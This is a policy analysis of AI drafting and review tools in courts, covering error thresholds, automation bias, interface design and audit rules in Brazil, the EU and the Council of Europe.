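Once each answer has a score, the system needs a threshold below which it defers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and the error rate among answered items is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 12 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its error rate is 2%. A higher threshold usually lowers both.

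Saka's results show how much a strict error limit can reduce the share of cases a system answers. Saka tested a system on 1,000 European human rights cases, aiming to keep errors below 5% of the cases it answered. The tuned system answered only 14% of cases, leaving the other 86% for people to handle, and 96.8% of its answers were right. An untuned version answered 29% of cases, but only 86% of its answers were right. Saka works for a legal AI company, but the low share of cases answered is an unfavourable result for the technology.

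The 5% limit also held only for the common result. About 90% of the cases were violations, and for the rarer finding of no violation, the system exceeded the limit in 46% of the trials. Default review poses the same problem because the files that matter most, the defective ones, are rare. A court should measure errors separately for the files the system approves and for the defective files, rather than rely on one overall rate.

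*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to set the threshold. The developer runs the system on cases with known answers and, for each possible threshold, calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The developer then picks the threshold that lets the system answer the most cases while keeping this upper estimate below the chosen limit. Small tests can't support strict limits, because even if the system makes no errors, it takes 59 answered cases to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%.

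The right confidence threshold depends on what errors cost. Saka's rule is that a system should answer only if its confidence exceeds 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). If a review costs the court $20 and a wrongful judgment does $800 of harm, the threshold is 1 − 20/800, or 97.5%.

This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they catch only 60% of the errors sent to them, each review prevents less harm, and the threshold falls to 1 − 20/(0.6 × 800), or about 95.8%. Saka similarly warns that sending a case to a person may not improve the result. A court that wants to defer more questions to its staff also has to give staff enough time to answer them well.

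### An invented example: 50 defective files in 1,000

A tool can find most defects and still leave a court worse off. In an invented example, a court receives 1,000 files, 50 of them defective, and staff without a tool miss 20 of the defective files. With a tool, staff catch 80% of the defective files it flags but none of the others, because they stop checking files without a flag. They therefore miss more defective files than before if the tool flags fewer than 38 of the 50.

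If the tool flags a share *s* of the 50 defects, staff catch 50 × 0.8*s* and miss 50(1 − 0.8*s*). A tool that flags 90% of the defects reduces the misses from 20 to 14, but one that flags 60% raises them to 26. The tool reduces misses only if it flags more than 75% of the defects.

Suppose the tool also flags 190 good files. At *s* = 0.9, staff see 45 genuine flags and 190 false ones, so fewer than one flag in five is genuine. People who have just dismissed ten false flags may only glance at the next flag. If fatigue reduces the share of flagged defects they catch from 80% to 67%, they again miss 20 defects and the benefit is gone. If the share falls to 60%, they miss 23.

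A lower threshold for flagging would raise *s* but also produce more false flags. The court could instead give staff more time per flag. Reviewing 1,000 files at four minutes each takes 4,000 minutes. If staff spent all that time on the 235 flagged files, they would have 17 minutes for each, more than the students in the Stanford audit took. But nobody would then open the other 765 files, five of which are defective.

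The invented numbers rest on a harsh assumption, that staff catch nothing the tool misses. The students in Los Angeles corrected most of the tool's mistakes, but they had more time and were new to it. A busy clerk who has seen it be right for months might come closer to catching nothing. Accepting the court's own tool also gives the clerk some protection from blame if a judgment turns out to be wrong, as with Kentucky's bail recommendations.

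A court can't run this calculation without knowing *s*, which is hard to measure. Worledge and colleagues report the share of defects that students found with and without the tool, but not the share that the tool flagged by itself. Sampling the unflagged files is slow. In the example, a careful review of 100 would probably find one defect or none, and only two or three with the weaker tool. The court would need to review several hundred, or add files it already knows to be defective.

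### Questions without a reliable score

All of these methods need a right answer to compare with. There is a right answer to whether a citation exists and whether the sums, names and dates match the file. A payment on 4 December 2018 puts a lawsuit filed in March 2023 outside a four-year limit, and a calculator is better than a language model at working that out.

A single sentence of the California statute requires a court to refuse default judgment to a debt buyer who has not complied, and provides that the court "may, in its discretion," dismiss the whole case. Software can check compliance, but no past record proves that dismissal is the right choice in the next case. Past records also can't prove whether a witness is credible or how to read a law that no court has yet interpreted. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which is evidence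 of what someone said outside court. Until they decide, the tool can't be right or wrong about what those rules require.

A model could still learn to predict how judges usually answer such questions, and its predictions might even be well calibrated. But a score of 90% would then mean that most judges would probably believe the witness, not that the witness is telling the truth. A judge who sees "credible: 90%" next to testimony could easily confuse the two.

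There is therefore a strong case for the system refusing to draft these parts. It can't warn the judge when it gets them wrong, and they will sound as confident as the parts it can check. Refusing also leaves the judge to write the passages where the act of writing is most likely to change the outcome.

There are two serious objections to leaving a question blank for the judge. First, judges may paste the question into a private chatbot, where the court has no log and no control over the answer. Second, a question that the system could answer at the start of a case may later need the judge's decision. Whether a claim is on time is simple arithmetic until the debtor says that someone else made the last payment, and then it depends on whom the judge believes. The system would have to detect the change, and Demir's results suggest that many models are bad at recognising when none of the available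 answers fits.

A reasonable compromise is for the system to supply the relevant evidence but leave the conclusion to the court. In the rent dispute, the system could draft the dates and calculate the rent. It would leave a blank for whether the tenant obstructed the repair, and quote the text message and her testimony that the plumber came at ten at night. The judge could not sign until someone had filled in the blank. This would not stop a judge from using a private chatbot, but it would give them less reason to. It would also limit the harm if the quotes are one-sided, because the judge would at least have to consider the question.

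### Interfaces that keep people checking

How a system presents its output also affects how closely people check it. The evidence is limited relative to the number of proposals, and little of it involves judges.

One option is to hide the draft until the judge has recorded a view. Two experiments mentioned earlier suggest that people follow a machine's advice less if they first make a provisional judgment. But this is only useful when the advice is bad. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025), an economist's critique of research on the subject, uses as its main example an experiment in which online workers predicted students' exam results with an AI's help. Every change that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones, so overall performance hardly changed.

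Hiding good advice can also lead to worse decisions. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults on common errors of reasoning. In one task, participants chose a taxi route after an unlucky delay on the better of two roads. Without AI, the delay made people 32 percentage points more likely to switch to the worse road. Among those who had to consult a chatbot first, the effect was 10 points, significantly smaller than among those who could choose whether to open it. In a shopping task, however, the compulsory chatbot made a misleading offer more effective. The results are also uncertain because 30% of the people who had to use the chatbot dropped out, compared with 6% of those without one.

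For courts, this favours hiding the draft in contested cases, where the judge has to form a view anyway and an early suggestion could do the most damage. In default review, hiding the tool's answers would cancel much of the time saved. A court could instead hide them in a random 5% of files and compare the staff's decisions with them afterwards, which would also reveal some of the defects the tool misses.

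Another option is to show the judge the best draft for the opposite outcome. This would counter the echo that Liu and Li describe, because the judge would see that the system can produce equally good arguments for either side. No study seems to have tested this on judges. Demir's finding that disagreement between two models points to errors is encouraging, but it concerns questions with one right answer. The Behavioural Insights Team tried a chatbot that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers. It made people's answers to two moral dilemmas more consistent, but did not significantly reduce the influence of money already spent, whereas direct advice did. Two drafts take twice as long to read, so a court might reserve them for close cases.

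Legal research offers better support for marking sentences that have no source. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with 206 law students in which software that highlighted passages in legal complaints cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time. They also cite research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, while evidence they could check made them rely less. None of this research directly tested warnings on unsupported sentences. The main danger is that readers will treat every unmarked sentence as verified. Marking sentences also cannot reveal omissions, such as a plumber whom the draft never mentions.

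Courts can also measure checking directly by planting test errors. In the experiment that Collins criticises, the researchers secretly reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions. Workers who had 25 seconds for each answer rejected the reversed predictions more often than workers who had less time, although the result was barely significant. A court could add 20 defective files a month to the review queue and set the tool to wrongly approve half of them. Staff who caught nine of the ten flagged files but only two of the ten unflagged ones would be relying on the tool to flag defects.

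Planted test files must use fictional defendants, and the software must prevent anyone from entering a judgment in them. Staff should know that the tests exist, and the court should use the results to adjust time limits and thresholds before it considers using them to appraise anyone. For judges, the method fits best in training, because a planted error in a real draft could end up in a signed judgment.

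## Brazil: a national council that registers and classifies court AI

In Brazil, one national body, the National Council of Justice (CNJ), sets the rules for AI in nearly every court, whereas Stanford researchers built and tested the Los Angeles tool with a single court. Since 2025, the CNJ has required courts to classify their AI systems by risk and enter them in a shared register. Software that drafts on a judge's instructions counts as low risk, and judges do not have to tell the parties that they used it.

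### A ruling every 56 minutes

Brazil had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, or two for every five people, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani tool of the same name. Each judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year on average and issues about 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 56 minutes for each final ruling, not counting time spent on procedural rulings, which is about a third of the time Shenzhen's judges have.

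Brazilian courts also have the digital files that AI needs. They began introducing electronic case processing in 2006, and by 2021 parties filed 97.2% of new cases electronically. The council's database, CODEX, combines documents and data from more than 337 million proceedings, and developers can use it to train models.

The council supervises every court except the Supreme Court but does not decide cases. It began by supervising court administration and disciplining judges, and later took on planning, regulation and innovation, according to *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026). Its members include judges, prosecutors, lawyers and representatives of civil society. Trial judges still run their own offices and staff, so they can try new software without waiting for a national project.

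### MARIA and ASSIS

The Supreme Court introduced its drafting tool, MARIA, in December 2024. MARIA drafts summaries and headnotes (short statements of what a ruling decided) for judicial opinions, and the justices can edit and approve them. A justice who knows the opinion can check the headnote against it in a few minutes, so drafting headnotes is a fairly safe use of AI. The council's rules do not bind the Supreme Court, so they do not apply to MARIA.

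ASSIS, from the Rio de Janeiro State Court, does more of the judge's work than MARIA. It connects to the court's case management system and, at a judge's request, produces summaries and draft decisions based on the case file and existing case law. Judges review the drafts from both systems, but with ASSIS they have to compare the draft with a whole file instead of one finished opinion.

VICTOR, an older Supreme Court system, checks whether an appeal involves one of 28 constitutional issues that the court has already recognised as important enough to hear. It returns "inconclusive" when a match is uncertain, and a civil servant reviews every result. The council's rules do not require drafting tools to flag uncertainty in this way.

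### Where drafting falls

The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) took effect that July. Ferrari and colleagues describe three levels of risk, but the resolution's annex has only two, high and low, plus a list of banned uses. It classifies the tasks closest to drafting as follows:

| Task | Risk |
|---|---|
| Improving a text that a person has written, without materially changing the result | Low |
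| Drafting supporting text on the judge's instructions, with the judge supervising and finalising it | Low |
| Summarising documents under human supervision | Low |
| Finding relevant precedents | Low |
| Assessing evidence in contested cases | High |
| Reaching conclusions on how the law applies to the facts, including the amount of damages | High |

Decide-first drafting is therefore usually low risk and draft-first drafting high risk. The distinction is sensible, but the same software can do both. ASSIS only writes up the decision when a judge tells it who wins and why, but it has to work out how the law applies when the judge opens a new file and asks for a draft. Courts must consider a tool's potential uses as well as its intended ones, so a tool that can do both arguably belongs in the high-risk class.

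The low-risk class also includes any task that prepares for a high-risk one. A summary of the evidence is therefore low risk, even though an omission could decide the case, as with the summaries that Quebec allows. Barboza and Buss (2026) similarly argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* (Who decides what the judge sees?) that the resolution still does not control decisive stages of judging.

The resolution bans four kinds of system outright:

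- systems whose results people cannot review or change
- systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as grounds for a ruling, or that profile people to justify decisions in labour cases
- systems that rank people by behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are
- systems that recognise emotions from biometric patterns.

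The second ban would probably cover Kentucky's bail score, which relied partly on prior convictions. The first ban does little about automation bias because it concerns what the software allows, so a judge who could change every draft but never does is not using a banned system.

### Judges with their own chatbot accounts

Under the resolution, judges should preferably use AI through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court has no system tailored to judicial work, judges and staff may subscribe to a commercial one. They must take training, and the provider may not use their data to train its models without express authorisation. They may not enter confidential documents unless they anonymise them first or have equivalent technical protection. They also may not use a commercial chatbot for any high-risk task, so a judge who pastes a rent file into a private account and asks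 who should win is breaking the rules even if the file contains nothing confidential.

Ferrari and colleagues go further and say that judges may not ask generative AI what to decide. The resolution is less strict. It bans AI from making decisions autonomously, without the judge's guidance and review, but it provides for high-risk systems that reach conclusions on how the law applies. A court that met the extra requirements could build such a system for its judges.

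When generative AI helps write a ruling, the judge chooses whether to mention it, but the court's internal system must record it automatically. Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, reports that a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges explains the rule the same way and says AI can take part in practically every stage of preparing a decision without the judge expressly telling the parties.

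Brazil's record is automatic, unlike Colombia's, but the court's software cannot easily detect when a judge copies text from a private chatbot in another window. Judges must report subscriptions to such chatbots to their court, so this part of the record depends on their honesty.

The record may also contain too little, because the resolution requires a label showing that AI was used but not a full log of the instructions, the output and the judge's changes. It even requires systems that courts buy to offer a way to delete prompts or avoid storing them, which could eliminate the same kind of evidence as England's advice to turn off chat histories.

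### One tool from proposal to audit

Suppose a state court wants to build a tool called Rascunho (Portuguese for "draft") for rent disputes. The tool would read the case file, propose how much the tenant owes and write the reasons. It is high risk because it applies the law to the facts. The court registers the project on Sinapses, the council's platform for AI systems, after preliminary studies and before development starts. The court must update the entry with every important new version.

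The court also assesses the risk, using criteria set by the National Committee on Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary, which helps the council apply the resolution. The resolution recommends doing this assessment during testing. That is late for Rascunho, because a court that first assumed it was low-risk would discover the mistake only after building it.

Before judges start using Rascunho, the court has to explain in plain language how the tool works and set up automatic logs where technically possible. It also prepares an impact assessment, which examines how the tool could affect fundamental rights and how to prevent harm. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors and public defenders should be able to follow this work and read the reports. The court publishes the conclusions on Sinapses and keeps the assessment up to date while the tool is in use.

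Judge Lima then uses Rascunho in the rent dispute. Rascunho misses the photographed text message, and Lima signs a draft saying that the tenant owes nothing. The court's system records that AI helped write the judgment, but the judgment does not mention this.

The landlord appeals, and the appeal court notices the missing message. Courts must report "adverse events" to the committee within 72 hours of identifying them and describe the causes and the corrections made. These include incidents that harm the system's operation, data security or the provision of services. A wrong draft could count as harm to the service, but the court could also treat it as Lima's mistake and report nothing.

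The committee can still order an audit, and the bar association can request one if there are signs that the tool violates fundamental rights. Under the committee's internal rules, the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), the committee's president cannot dismiss a request from the bar, prosecutors, public defenders or a federal body without putting it to the committee. The landlord has no such guarantee and may not know that the court uses the tool. If the auditors find a fault, the committee sets a deadline for correcting it. If they find discriminatory bias that cannot be removed, the court must withdraw Rascunho and cancel its registration.

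If Rascunho only wrote reasons for a result that Lima had chosen, the court could register just a few basic details shortly before the tool went into use and would not need an impact assessment. Courts thus have an incentive to describe their tools as writing aids. The committee can correct a classification, but raising a tool's risk level takes an absolute majority of its voting members, while lowering it takes only a simple majority of those present.

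Council members, judges and court staff hold all the votes on the committee. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) changed the committee's membership to include three council members, one of them responsible for data protection, but kept this division. The people who buy and use the tools therefore make the final decision on how risky the tools are. *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário* (Brochado and Soares, 2026) also discusses the limits of letting the judiciary regulate itself.

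### Evidence on whether the rules work

In Brazil, 94% of judicial bodies now use AI, according to *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026). Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use it, according to council data reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). Disclosure is optional, so the 5.5% figure does not show that judges are breaking the rules. If it counts judges who never use AI, the share of AI users who disclose is higher. But it suggests that most parties cannot tell from the judgment whether AI helped write it.

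Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a civil judge in São Paulo, says he built AI into his office's workflow with his staff and insists that they check everything. He told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he agreed to move to a civil court only because he was willing to explore AI, given the "absurd" volume of repetitive work. This is one judge's account of his own office, and with less than an hour per ruling, thorough checking must be difficult for many of his colleagues.

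None of these figures measures errors. The committee's annual report should eventually provide better evidence, because it must cover the results of audits and impact assessments and recommend corrections. The most useful figures would be the share of high-risk tools with a published assessment and the number of audits that led a court to change or withdraw a tool. The length of the register would be less useful, because registering a tool doesn't show that anyone tested it.

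Courts had until March 2026 to bring their existing tools into line with the resolution, but the committee did not get its internal rules, including procedures for handling complaints and reclassifying tools, until the following month. It may have worked without them before then.

The number of disciplinary cases would be a poor measure of how well the rules work. The committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character", in the resolution's words, and can only refer them to the responsible body. The council can discipline judges, but someone has to notice the error first, so a low number of cases could mean either that judges are careful or that nobody is finding their mistakes.

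### Brazil, China and the United States

Ferrari and colleagues compare Brazil with China, where the Supreme People's Court directs court AI centrally, and with the United States. They conclude that Brazil and China moved from isolated pilots to widespread use because they combined large collections of digital court data with sustained institutional support. The United States has between 15,000 and 17,000 state and municipal courts, but only about 50 were reportedly testing AI tools for research, document review and case management. Local US experiments suit individual courts and protect their independence, but spread more slowly.

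The article does not rank the three countries and finds that no single form of governance guarantees success, but it credits Brazil's council with balancing innovation against constitutional safeguards. Isabela Ferrari, a co-author and Brazilian federal judge, belonged to the working group that drafted the resolution, so she is partly assessing her own work. The authors acknowledge that the section on Brazil draws on her experience, while those on China and the United States rely on public documents and other people's research.

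The article's explanation for the spread of AI is plausible, since a court cannot easily automate paper files. But adoption is a weak measure of success for a drafting system. The article has no comparable error rates for the three countries, so it cannot show whether courts catch more bad drafts under Brazil's register and risk classes than under the looser American rules.

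## European rules on auditing and record-keeping for court AI

The European Union's AI Act would probably treat software that writes reasons on a judge's instructions as high-risk, whereas Brazil treats it as low risk. Under the Act, the developer would have to test the software, build in automatic logs and register it. But developers do most of the checking themselves, and these duties don't apply to court systems until December 2027. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, recommends independent audits, but its advice is not binding. To find out how judges use a drafting system, an auditor may need to read their prompts and rejected drafts, which many judges would see as a threat to their independence.

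### What makes a court system high-risk

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in every EU country. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, and point 8(a) includes systems intended to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Courts may use these systems, but developers and courts must meet extra requirements.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system falls under this list depends on the purpose its developer sets for it, so a developer can't avoid the high-risk classification just by requiring a judge to approve every draft. The Commission published the guidelines for consultation in May 2026, and the final version may differ.

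A listed system can still escape the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
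- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing a file.

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict traits such as their reliability or behaviour. Developers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for an exemption, though the Commission wants them to read the conditions narrowly.

The focus on intended purpose leaves out much of the AI use that has caused trouble so far. Developers do not usually intend general chatbots for deciding lawsuits, so a judge who asks one which side should win is probably not using a system that its developer had to treat as high-risk. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. This could apply to a court that officially adopts a chatbot for drafting, but a judge with a private account is unlikely to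 carry out those duties.

### A checker, a writer of reasons and Frauke

Suppose a judge finishes the judgment in the rent dispute and uses a tool to check it for contradictions, and the tool finds two different dates for the heating failure. The tool should be exempt, because the Commission gives flagging contradictions in finished work as an example of the second condition. It would lose the exemption if it were also meant to propose that the tenant owes 900 euros instead of 450, because an improvement must not change anyone's legal or economic position.

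To be exempt, a checker that compares the judgment with other rulings must meet the third condition. It may run only after the judge has finished, and it may report an unusual result but not propose a new one. The Chinese platform that predicts a sentence and compares it with the judge's choice would probably not meet this condition. If a court also used the results to appraise judges, the software could be profiling them, and profiling rules out any exemption.

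Decide-first drafting is harder to classify. The European Commission lists as high-risk a system that analyses a case and drafts judgments "or their parts, in particular the reasoning part". A developer could argue that the judge has already completed the decision and the software only improves its presentation, but a judge who has chosen a result without explaining it has not completed the reasons, so there is nothing yet to improve. A tool that polishes four pages the judge wrote is therefore exempt, while one that expands a note such as "450 euros, plumber turned away" into four pages is probably high-risk. The draft guidelines do not settle how to classify a tool that works from a page of the judge's notes.

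The district court in Frankfurt, Germany, has tested a system called Frauke on air passengers' claims for delayed or cancelled flights. The court receives thousands of these claims, and many are nearly identical. Frauke, developed with IBM, extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the parties' documents. It then offers standard passages to the judge, who decides the case and assembles the judgment from them.

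On its own, extracting the flight details would probably be exempt as preparatory work. But the Commission assesses connected functions as a single system, and one of its examples closely resembles Frauke. That software extracts facts from repetitive claims, finds similar rulings and suggests text for the decision based on their outcomes, which makes the whole system high-risk. Frauke would influence the result less if it offered passages only after the judge had entered the outcome, but it would probably still be high-risk because the Commission also allows no exemption for software that drafts small-claims decisions from templates.

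The Commission's draft guidelines are more lenient towards chronologies. A system that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence falls outside point 8(a), because the Commission regards this as organising material without evaluating it. That is questionable, since a timeline that omits important evidence could mislead the judge as much as a bad paragraph of reasons, yet its developer would have none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

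### Who does the checking

The EU AI Act divides auditing and record-keeping duties between the system's developer and its user, which here is the court. A court that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

| Duty | Who carries it out | Is there an outside check? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Developer identifies foreseeable risks, tests the system and reduces them | Not before use |
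| Automatic logs | Developer builds them in; whoever controls the logs keeps them for at least six months | Authorities can request access |
| Human oversight | Developer designs the controls; court assigns trained people | Not before use |
| Monitoring | Court follows the instructions, watches for problems and reports serious incidents | Reports go to the developer and the authority |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Court, before first use | Authority receives the result but does not approve it |
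| Registration | Developer and court | Anyone can read the public database |
| Conformity assessment | Developer checks its own system against the Act | No outside assessor for court systems |

Conformity assessment is the closest thing to an audit before a system goes into use. An independent body assesses some other high-risk products, but developers of court systems examine their own documentation and quality controls, then sign a declaration that the system complies. A justice ministry that built a drafting system would therefore certify the system itself.

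An outside body, the national market surveillance authority, can demand documents and investigate. For court AI, this must be the data protection authority or a body with similar independence. Under Article 74(8), its work must also not affect the independence of judges or interfere with their judicial activities. The authority can clearly test the software under this rule, but it is less clear whether it can read the drafts in a particular lawsuit.

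Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of this bias, understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. But awareness is a weak safeguard, and the Act does not require courts to measure how many errors judges miss. A court could train its judges on automation bias and show them how to stop the system, and they could still sign every draft without reading it.

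Article 12 of the AI Act requires a system to record events that help identify risks and monitor its operation, but it does not specifically require court systems to log prompts or rejected drafts. A log might show that a judge opened the tool at 10:14 and which version ran, but not what the tool wrote. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Colombia's Constitutional Court, for example, ruled on Judge Padilla's use of ChatGPT 18 months after his judgment.

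A court must tell people when a high-risk system assists in decisions about them, and anyone harmed by such a decision can ask what role the system played. That is more than parties can expect in England or Brazil. However, these rights apply only if the system is classified as high-risk, and the developer makes the initial classification.

### The postponement to December 2027

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, made it law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. The 2024 text set a later deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use.

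The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Developers who follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so the standards matter a great deal when developers assess themselves. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the others.

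The amendment also weakened a duty on training. Developers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Another change helps audits by allowing courts that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed only developers to do this. A court could use such data to check whether its drafting system treats defendants from different ethnic groups alike.

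### The Council of Europe's advice on drafting

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) also covers many countries outside the EU. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) advise courts to introduce AI in three phases, starting with administrative work and moving on to routine orders. Courts should use AI for drafts that incorporate case law only in the last part of the third phase, in highly standardised procedures. Before each step, the court needs a positive evaluation of the earlier ones and a plan for reversing the change.

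The guidelines suggest piloting AI on payment orders and small claims where all the evidence is in documents. The rent dispute would be a poor choice despite its small value, because the judge has to decide whether to believe the tenant about the plumber. Cases involving children or imprisonment require full human judgment, and AI may provide only technical support.

CEPEJ goes further on disclosure than most of the rules for judges, saying that parties have the right to know which elements of a judgment AI helped to produce. It also says judges should be able to opt out of AI suggestions and should not have to justify departing from one. Kentucky's bail rule, which required judges to give a reason for an override, would go against this advice. CEPEJ also recommends independent technical audits and checks for bias, and warns developers against making systems as persuasive as possible.

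Some of CEPEJ's recommendations are hard to reconcile with the technology or with each other. CEPEJ wants courts to use only interpretable models, which show how they reach their results. A strict reading would exclude today's large language models, even though the guidelines assume elsewhere that courts will use them. The guidelines also rule out delegating legal reasoning to AI, but allow it to propose drafts with the relevant case law. A court could probably comply with both by having the judge write the disputed part of the reasons.

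Courts were already using generative AI when CEPEJ adopted the guidelines in December 2025. In an October survey of its network of national representatives, 46% of respondents confirmed that their courts used it. Of these, 74% mentioned standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and 52% mentioned customised tools. Most uses were summaries and other editorial help, and nobody reported using AI to produce numerical estimates of a case's likely outcome.

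### The judges' council and national practice

The Council of Europe's governments also commissioned the CCJE's *Opinion No. 29* (2026), on AI in judicial decision-making. A working group finished the draft in Brussels in June, and the CCJE (2026) planned to adopt it at a meeting on 23–25 November. It is unclear whether the CCJE did so or what the final opinion recommends on drafting. The CCJE's 2019 opinion required a judicial assistant's draft to build on the judge's decision-making, so it would be surprising if the new one gave software more latitude.

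To prepare the opinion, the CCJE asked its members who designs court AI, who oversees it and whether judges have a say. Its *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) contains replies from 39 countries. Albania replied that its courts use no AI and that no body is specifically responsible for overseeing it. Ordinary judicial discipline and data protection law would apply instead. In early 2026, Albania's prime minister offered to give judges an AI legal assistant within about a year. The reply adds that the government has announced its AI projects without first consulting judges' institutions.

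Italy's justice ministry ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the judges' governing council updated its AI guidelines in response. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice* reports that the council accepted Copilot's access to court documents on condition that the problems found in the trial are corrected. This gives judges some control over a tool the government chose, although the council was reacting to a trial the ministry had already run.

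Spain's judicial council issued an instruction in January 2026 that allows AI only as support under "real, conscious, and effective human control". Software may not assess evidence or apply the law by itself. The council has also opened disciplinary proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT to draft a judgment. As in Chubut, the use of AI came to light by mistake, in this case because the judge left the questions in the text. According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*, the official handling the case proposed a 15-day suspension and a fine of 501 euros, while prosecutors wanted the case dropped because they saw no disciplinary offence.

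### Who may read a judge's prompts

The judge in the rent dispute might ask a drafting system for reasons why the tenant owes 900 euros, find them weak and ask for reasons for 450 instead. The judge has worked carefully, but the landlord's lawyer could quote the rejected draft in an appeal. When several judges decide a case together, their prompts could also reveal who argued for what. German judges must keep deliberations and votes secret even after they leave office, so a log of a panel's prompts may be as sensitive as minutes of its meeting.

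Several parties might still want access to the logs. An appeal court may need to know whether the judge decided before using the system, and a regulator may be looking for a fault in the software. A court president may want to know who signs drafts unread, but presidents often influence judges' careers, so their access is the riskiest. The government may also be able to read the logs if it runs the servers. CEPEJ wants judicial data to stay under the exclusive control of the judiciary, but it also accepts infrastructure run by other public bodies. A court could meet both conditions by encrypting the logs and giving only the judiciary the keys.

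Outsiders can do much of an audit without real prompts by testing the system on invented or closed cases, which reveals nothing about a judge. But such tests measure only the software, and a court also needs to know how many of the software's errors remain after the judge's review.

A court could publish aggregate statistics on how many drafts judges signed unchanged and how often they altered the outcome, without naming anyone. The groups have to be large enough to conceal individual figures. If only two judges hear rent cases, for example, each can work out the other's figure from the average. A high share of unchanged drafts would also be ambiguous, since the drafts might be good.

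Finding serious errors from the software requires comparing its drafts with the case files. A judicial council could appoint retired judges to review a random sample of cases, with names removed, after the time for appeal has passed. They would see the file, the system's draft and the signed judgment, but not the prompts or any rejected drafts. If 2% of judgments contained a serious error from the software, a sample of 50 would contain none of these errors about 36% of the time. With a sample of 200, the chance falls to about 2%.

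In a dispute over a single case, the court could keep the full log sealed. If a party had good reason to believe that the software decided the case, an appeal court could ask the log's keeper a narrow question, such as whether the judge recorded an outcome before opening the tool. The keeper would answer yes or no with a time stamp, and the drafts would stay private.

Judges can object that even a sealed log will make them cautious. They may stop asking for the best argument against their own view if they fear that someone will read the request. This would be a serious loss, because such requests are among the better uses of AI. The Superior Court of Québec avoided this problem by giving its leadership no access to judges' conversations with the assistants. A ban on using logs in appraisals would reduce the fear, though probably not remove it. In Pakistan, judges who knew the system stored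 their prompts still asked it how to rule, but they were volunteers in a research project. Without any log, the court would have to rely on what judges remember and choose to disclose.

Another objection is that judges who audit judges will protect each other. Brazil's committee, on which only people from the judiciary can vote, has the same weakness. But giving the drafts to a ministry would be worse, since the government is often a party in court. It would be better for outside specialists to test the software and publish their results, while judges review the sampled cases and publish the number of errors. The specialists could also check that the judges drew the sample at random.

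In *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026), published by a Spanish judges' association, Piñeiro Vilas argues that judges need "cognitive independence", the practical ability to form their own view. A drafting system that steers thousands of judgments in one direction threatens this independence more than a reviewer who reads 200 old files and cannot change any of them. No individual appeal would reveal the pattern, though some judges may reject auditing altogether on the principle that only an appeal should examine the quality of a decision.

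The hardest case is an auditor who finds that someone lost a home because of an invented fact. Only counting the error in a total leaves a known injustice in place, but telling the parties turns the audit into a second appeal that nobody requested and identifies the judge. The auditor should probably tell the parties when the error may have changed the outcome, because protecting judges' independence does not require hiding a mistake from the person it harmed. This would help only if national law allowed the case to be reopened after the appeal deadline, so a court should settle that question before it draws the first sample.
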